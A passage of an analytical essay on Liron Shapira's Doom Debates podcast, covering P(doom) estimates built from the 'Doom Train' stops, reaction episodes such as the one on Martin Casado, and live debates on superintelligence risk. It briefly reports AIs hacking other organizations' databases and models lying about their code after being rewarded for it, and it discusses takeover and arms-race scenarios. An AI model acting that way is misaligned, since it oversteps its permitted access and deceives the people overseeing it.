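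Shapira was delighted with the rise from 3% to 8% and compared it to a jump from 50% to more than 90%. He was right to think in odds, but the equivalent jump from 50% is to about 74%. Robins then said his gut feeling was still about 5%, so it isn't clear how far he believed the 8%.

### Robins a year later

In August 2026 Robins called his earlier adjustments a mistake. He now thought that most failed prophecies of doom had come from cranks and zealots, which made them a poor comparison for warnings from leading scientists. He also thought that insiders could overlook a danger, or see it and carry on. He dropped both factors and kept only the superforecasters. In a survey that May and June, the median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on that figure and 40% on his own:

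0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He might have trusted the superforecasters more, but they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Most of the increase from 3.38% to 17.42% comes from the new method, as Robins acknowledges. His old 37.5% would have produced 15.5% under the new formula, while his new 42.22% would have produced only 3.8% with the old factors. He also says that he could have adjusted logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%.

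The changes to individual stops are more informative because a reader can check and dispute the reasons for each one separately. Robins lowered his figure for stop 1 because of a year of progress in AI agents and mathematics. He lowered his figure for stop 4 partly because AIs had taken actions that they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organizations' databases. But he raised the combined figure for stops 5 and 6 because serious but survivable incidents had prompted companies and officials to act.

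### Many small doubts and long chains

The Doom Train implies that anyone who thinks doom is unlikely must accept at least one stop. Some sceptics reply that they don't get off anywhere in particular. Suppose someone gives each of nine claims a 20% chance of being true and treats them as independent. They think each claim is probably false, but their chance of riding to the end is 0.8 to the ninth power, or 13%. Robins said something similar about his own optimism. He couldn't predict which good future would happen, but AGI might not arrive, it might go well, or people might pull through at the last minute. Asking for a percentage at each stop reveals this kind of view better than asking only "where do you get off?"

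The opposite danger is that a long list makes doom look unlikely merely because it is long. A reader of Hanania's newsletter noted that the probability automatically approaches zero as the number of arguments against doom grows. Few people could say whether their doubt about a given stop was nearer 1% or 5%, yet in the 83-stop version, a 1% chance of getting off at each stop gives a P(doom) of 43%, while a 5% chance gives 1.4%.

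Shapira has raised this objection himself. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, used a chain of steps to reach a P(doom) of 2.6%. In Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), Shapira suggested that the chain might commit the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which people split a prediction into many stages and give each a moderate probability without properly assuming that the earlier stages have happened. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome, as simply multiplying the probabilities of Robins's stops does.

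Five steps averaging 48% each multiply to 2.6%, so it is easy to reach a small total. But Shapira's case for doom also has many steps, and nine steps must average 93% each to reach 50%. He therefore can't dismiss Adelstein's figure just because it comes from a chain. He has to show that the probability of a particular step is too low or that a route to doom is missing. They did argue about one such step, whether current training methods make alignment by default likely.

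The totals are even less reliable because the stops aren't independent. Suppose someone considers two pictures of AI equally likely. In the first, each of five stops has a 10% chance of being true, and in the second, each has a 50% chance. Each stop then has an average chance of 30%, and multiplying the chances of staying on gives 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%. The correct figure is 31%, the average of 0.9 to the fifth power (59%) and 0.5 to the fifth power (3%). It is higher because passing each stop is evidence for the first, gloomier picture, which makes passing the next stop more likely.

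Shapira accepts that the stops aren't independent. He told Robins that he hadn't divided them precisely enough to multiply their percentages rigorously, and guessed that an AI doing the job well would use 11,000 stops in a dense network. He still described the product as a rough approximation. Because the total depends so much on the formula, the percentages are more useful for deciding what to argue about than for calculating it.

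Shapira also uses the stops to compare guests. He told Robins that the intelligent sceptics on his show get off at different stops, so there is no expert consensus against doom. Robins agreed that he would trust superforecasters less if they were split in this way. They have a point, because a sceptic who relies on one stop usually rejects the arguments for the others. But the split doesn't make sceptics as a group any less sceptical. If three people are each certain of a different stop, their average belief in each is one-third. Multiplying the two-thirds chances of staying on at each stop then gives a P(doom) of about 30%, although all three people put it at zero.

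Going through every stop can be tedious, too. Eneasz Brodski complained of "train fatigue" and suggested concentrating on a guest's one or two biggest stops. Shapira liked the idea and said he might try to identify them beforehand. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, a live debate from June 2026, Shapira (2026) reduced his case to three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, nobody will align the first superintelligences, and the outcome will be lethal even if somebody does. This is quicker, but the alignment claim covers much of stops 4, 7 and 8. A guest who rejects it still has to explain whether AI will be good because it is intelligent, because ordinary training happens to work, or because researchers solve a hard problem in time.

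## Reaction episodes, call-in shows and live debates

Most of the sceptics Shapira invites never come on the show, but he can still answer them in a reaction episode. He picks an interview, talk or article, plays or reads out a passage, says what he thinks it means and argues with it. In his February 2026 talk, *Why I Started Doom Debates*, he said that answering the weak arguments other hosts let pass made for "more of a fair fight". He also reacts to people who warn about AI themselves, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose warnings he thought too mild in a 2024 episode.

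### The Casado episode

In mid-2024 Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), explained his view of AI to Shapira's friend Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. Shapira replied on 31 July in Doom Debates' *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims* (2024), his longest episode so far at 2 hours 37 minutes.

Casado mainly argued that the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most kinds of situations are rare. An AI can therefore do most of its everyday work and still fail at most new problems. He pointed to self-driving cars, which had taken about $100 billion and, by his figures, still couldn't match Uber on cost. Shapira thought "heavy tail" was just a name for whatever current AI couldn't do. He said a car needs general intelligence to cope with everything, including another driver who gets out to argue with it.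 Evolution gave people that intelligence with fairly small changes to an ape's brain, so he expected AI to need only a few more big ideas.

Casado also said that language models more or less average what people have written, which makes them unreliable where examples are scarce. He called this kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging nearby data points. Shapira objected that many nonlinear layers produce something quite different from an average, and that people with Casado's view hadn't foreseen what the models could already do. He also compared the phrase "kernel smoothing" to a racist's coded language, suggesting that Casado really meant "stochastic parrot", a put-down for language models. That comparison was a low blow, though Shapira complained in the February 2026 talk about the "low blows" he used to hear on other podcasts.

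Finally, Casado thought an AI would have to simulate the physical world to act in it, and that no computer can simulate chaotic systems for long. Shapira said he had no idea where the air in his house was going, but he could still walk down to the kitchen for a snack. An intelligent agent ignores what it can't predict and works with the rest. This answers Casado well, because the limits he described apply to people too, and people still build things.

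### What Shapira left out

Shapira took some care to be fair. He played long stretches of the interview, recommended all of it and invited Casado to correct his paraphrases. His summary, that Casado gets off the Doom Train because he thinks the universe is too hard to simulate, matches Casado's closing remarks. But Shapira left out several passages relevant to his criticisms.

Shapira said repeatedly that Casado refused to make predictions. But when Labenz asked Casado to imagine telling an AI assistant in 2027 to book a flight and a hotel, Casado predicted that agents would get "80% there" and that people would then redesign websites to suit them. Shapira's clip starts partway through this answer and stops before the end, so his listeners heard neither the question nor the forecast.

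Shapira also asked how Casado decided what belonged in the tail. Casado had given an example on The Cognitive Revolution. A chatbot might answer 90% of IT help requests, but if most of those are password resets, people may still have to handle half of the distinct problems. Shapira didn't play this example, which answers his question only in part, since somebody still has to decide which requests count as the same problem.

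Shapira skipped the last third of the interview because, he said, it assumed that humanity wasn't doomed. Much of that section is about regulation, but Casado also argues that nuclear and biological threats can grow exponentially and that nobody has shown software doing the same. This is a direct objection to "foom", the runaway self-improvement that Shapira expects, and he doesn't answer it in the episode.

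Shapira also exaggerated an example. Labenz had predicted that within a year, biology models would start to learn how genes and proteins interact in cells, and that people would use them to look for medicines. Casado expected this too and called it "a little bit more insight". Shapira described it as an AI that could explain how to engineer a cell to produce whatever you wanted, then asked how Casado could be so unimpressed.

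Shapira may have made the cuts only to save time, but anyone who hadn't heard the original would think Casado had been much vaguer than he was.

### Casado's claims two years later

In May 2026 Shapira reissued the episode under a blunter title, *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. He added a short note saying that his own claims had been "aging well", without going through them individually.

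Shapira was right about the main disagreement, which was how far this kind of AI could go. That same month, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Averaging what mathematicians had written would not have produced this result, which Shapira covered in his 29 May livestream. Casado could reply that he always expected AI to do well in subjects with fixed rules, but he had also told Labenz that language models wouldn't become general reasoners beyond their training data.

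His claim about simulation was already doubtful in 2024. He said he would change his mind if AI could simulate systems for longer than ordinary software. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast had beaten the leading conventional weather model on most measures in forecasts of up to ten days, and had produced them much faster. Shapira didn't mention this, though it would have helped his argument more than the cell example.

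Casado did better on business. In the part Shapira skipped, he offered to bet a dollar that in two years no company would have 80% of the market for AI models, and he would have won. His forecast about agents can't be judged until 2027. In a16z's *Martin Casado on the Demand Forces Behind AI* (2026), he said that AI makes it easier to start programming but doesn't remove the need for experienced engineers. Shapira claimed in March 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had made him 700% more productive. These claims are compatible because Shapira was already an experienced programmer.

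Shapira's best prediction in 2024 was that AI mainly lacked the ability to reason in long chains and go back over its mistakes, and that a few new ideas might supply it. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. He said the last pieces might take two months, two years, twenty years or longer, a range so wide that almost nothing could have proved him wrong on timing. He criticized Casado for the same fault.

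### Round-ups, rehearsals and jokes

Shapira also collected shorter replies into round-ups of Twitter disputes. "Doom Tiffs #1" covered eight people, including Casado, and he named the next one "AI Twitter Beefs #2".

Shapira built four episodes around his 2024 debate with Robin Hanson: one in which he argued against doom, a second preparation episode, the debate itself, and a set of highlights with his analysis. This preparation may have shaped how he heard other people. When Casado described eighty years of steady progress, Shapira called it "basically the Robin Hanson take" and later wondered whether Casado also expected AGI to take a century, though Casado had given no such figure.

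Some segments are comic, such as the "Logic Cop" routine. In the Casado episode, Shapira replayed a clip of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Shapira had typed the question into GPT-3.5, which answered correctly, and he set the result to ominous film music. This joke is fair because anyone could test LeCun's claim, but the joke about coded slurs was only a guess about Casado's motives.

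### Callers and livestreams

By early 2026, listeners could join monthly question-and-answer shows and argue with Shapira. In the March show, a caller named Lee Cyrano spent half an hour arguing that superintelligence won't matter for decades. Another caller questioned instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with almost any goal will seek power and resources. Callers took up about half of the nearly two-hour show.

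Callers got a smaller share of the weekly livestreams that began in May. On 29 May they waited through an hour and a half of news and chat, including a conversation with Shapira's seven-year-old, Ezra, about ChatGPT and P(doom). Three callers then shared about 47 minutes. The first, Alverin, asked whether people could wait for signs of danger and then use an off switch. A week earlier, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* had mixed callers with a soundboard and the news that Anthropic had hired the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to work on recursive self-improvement. That hire weakens Casado's suggestion that fears of runaway self-improvement had no basis in real computing, though it doesn't show that the work will lead to a runaway.

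Callers can object as soon as Shapira misstates their views, and they don't need to be well known. But they speak only for themselves, so a good answer to a caller resolves little of the disagreement with Casado or LeCun. Shapira has also continued to work solo alongside the livestreams, including on a July 2026 "special report" about AI companies and coordinating a pause in development.

### Nine challengers at LessOnline

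On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira defended three claims for up to fifteen minutes each. Challengers queued at the stage, and Nagel called up the next person when half the audience had raised their flags. Nine people took ten turns, averaging less than four minutes each.

The claim that godlike superintelligence is coming soon drew little disagreement because Shapira defined "soon" so loosely. A challenger named Igor argued that training such a system might take more electricity than the world has, and doubted it would happen before 2032. Shapira said 2032 counted as soon, and later said the same of 2050.

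They disagreed more over whether anyone would align the first superintelligences. Shapira compared today's methods to an exam that a student passes by cheating, because developers see good answers without knowing why the AI gave them. Ishan replied that a new neural network has no urge to kill anyone, so training has no hidden hostility to cover up. He said that when a model lies about its code, its developers have accidentally rewarded lying. Shapira switched to arguing that self-copying AIs will spread as life did, whatever most AIs are like. Ishan asked for evidence, and the flags went up just as Shapira began to answer.

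Shapira had the most trouble defending the claim that even obedient superintelligences would be lethal. He described an arms race between many groups, each with its own superintelligence. William pointed out that the leading company might be a month or more ahead. He argued that if its AI was aligned and improved as fast as Shapira expects, it could stop the others from catching up. Soon afterwards, Marius told Shapira that he hadn't answered William properly, and asked whether a single winner wasn't the most likely outcome. Shapira said, "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way."

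If a single winner is as likely as not, Shapira's arms-race argument covers only about half of the futures in which alignment works, and he needs a separate argument for the rest. Marius found this gap because he could continue William's point from where the audience had cut it off. Other points were not taken up again that day. Peter Clarke, for example, had four minutes to argue that intelligent beings come to value life, though he later interviewed Shapira for about fifty minutes.

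### When the opponent isn't there

William needed about three minutes to get his argument across. Shapira first thought William was rejecting the premise, and it took several corrections before he accurately restated William's point that the first aligned AI would keep the peace. In an April 2026 debate about whether Yudkowsky had called for violence, John Alioto interrupted to say that Shapira was misstating a position, which nobody could do on Casado's behalf.

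Shapira ended the Casado episode by offering to debate him at any time, with a moderator if Casado wanted one. Nothing in the 2026 reissue suggests that Casado accepted. But Lee Cronin and the pseudonymous Twitter writer Roon, who both appeared in "Doom Tiffs #1", and Keith Duggar, who was the subject of a reaction, all debated Shapira later in 2024.

Casado had answered Shapira on Twitter a few days before the episode. Shapira asked how Casado's theory applied to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules but is very hard to predict. Casado distinguished search, which has fixed rules and a definite end, as in chess, from simulation, which follows physical processes. Shapira still found the distinction fuzzy, but by asking a few short questions he had got a clearer statement of it than he could find in the recording.

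Shapira can't reasonably be expected to wait for a guest. Casado was arguing in public against AI regulation, and people in his position could otherwise avoid criticism by turning down invitations. But an invitation doesn't make up for a misleading clip, since many listeners will never hear any reply. Shapira could have fixed much of the problem by playing the forecast about 2027, which takes less than a minute.

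Shapira reacted to Mike Israetel's "Solving the AI Alignment Problem" in 2024, had debated him by February 2026 and debated him again for two hours that May. Judging by the titles, the reaction dealt with Israetel's proposed solution, while the May debate covered the wider question of whether AI will "Kill Everyone, Or Make Everything Awesome". Shapira can say what is wrong with a proposal in a reaction, but he needs the guest there to find out whether the guest's optimism depends on that proposal. Israetel also brought in new viewers, including one of the video makers at the February talk, who said he had discovered the channel by staying up late to watch their debate.
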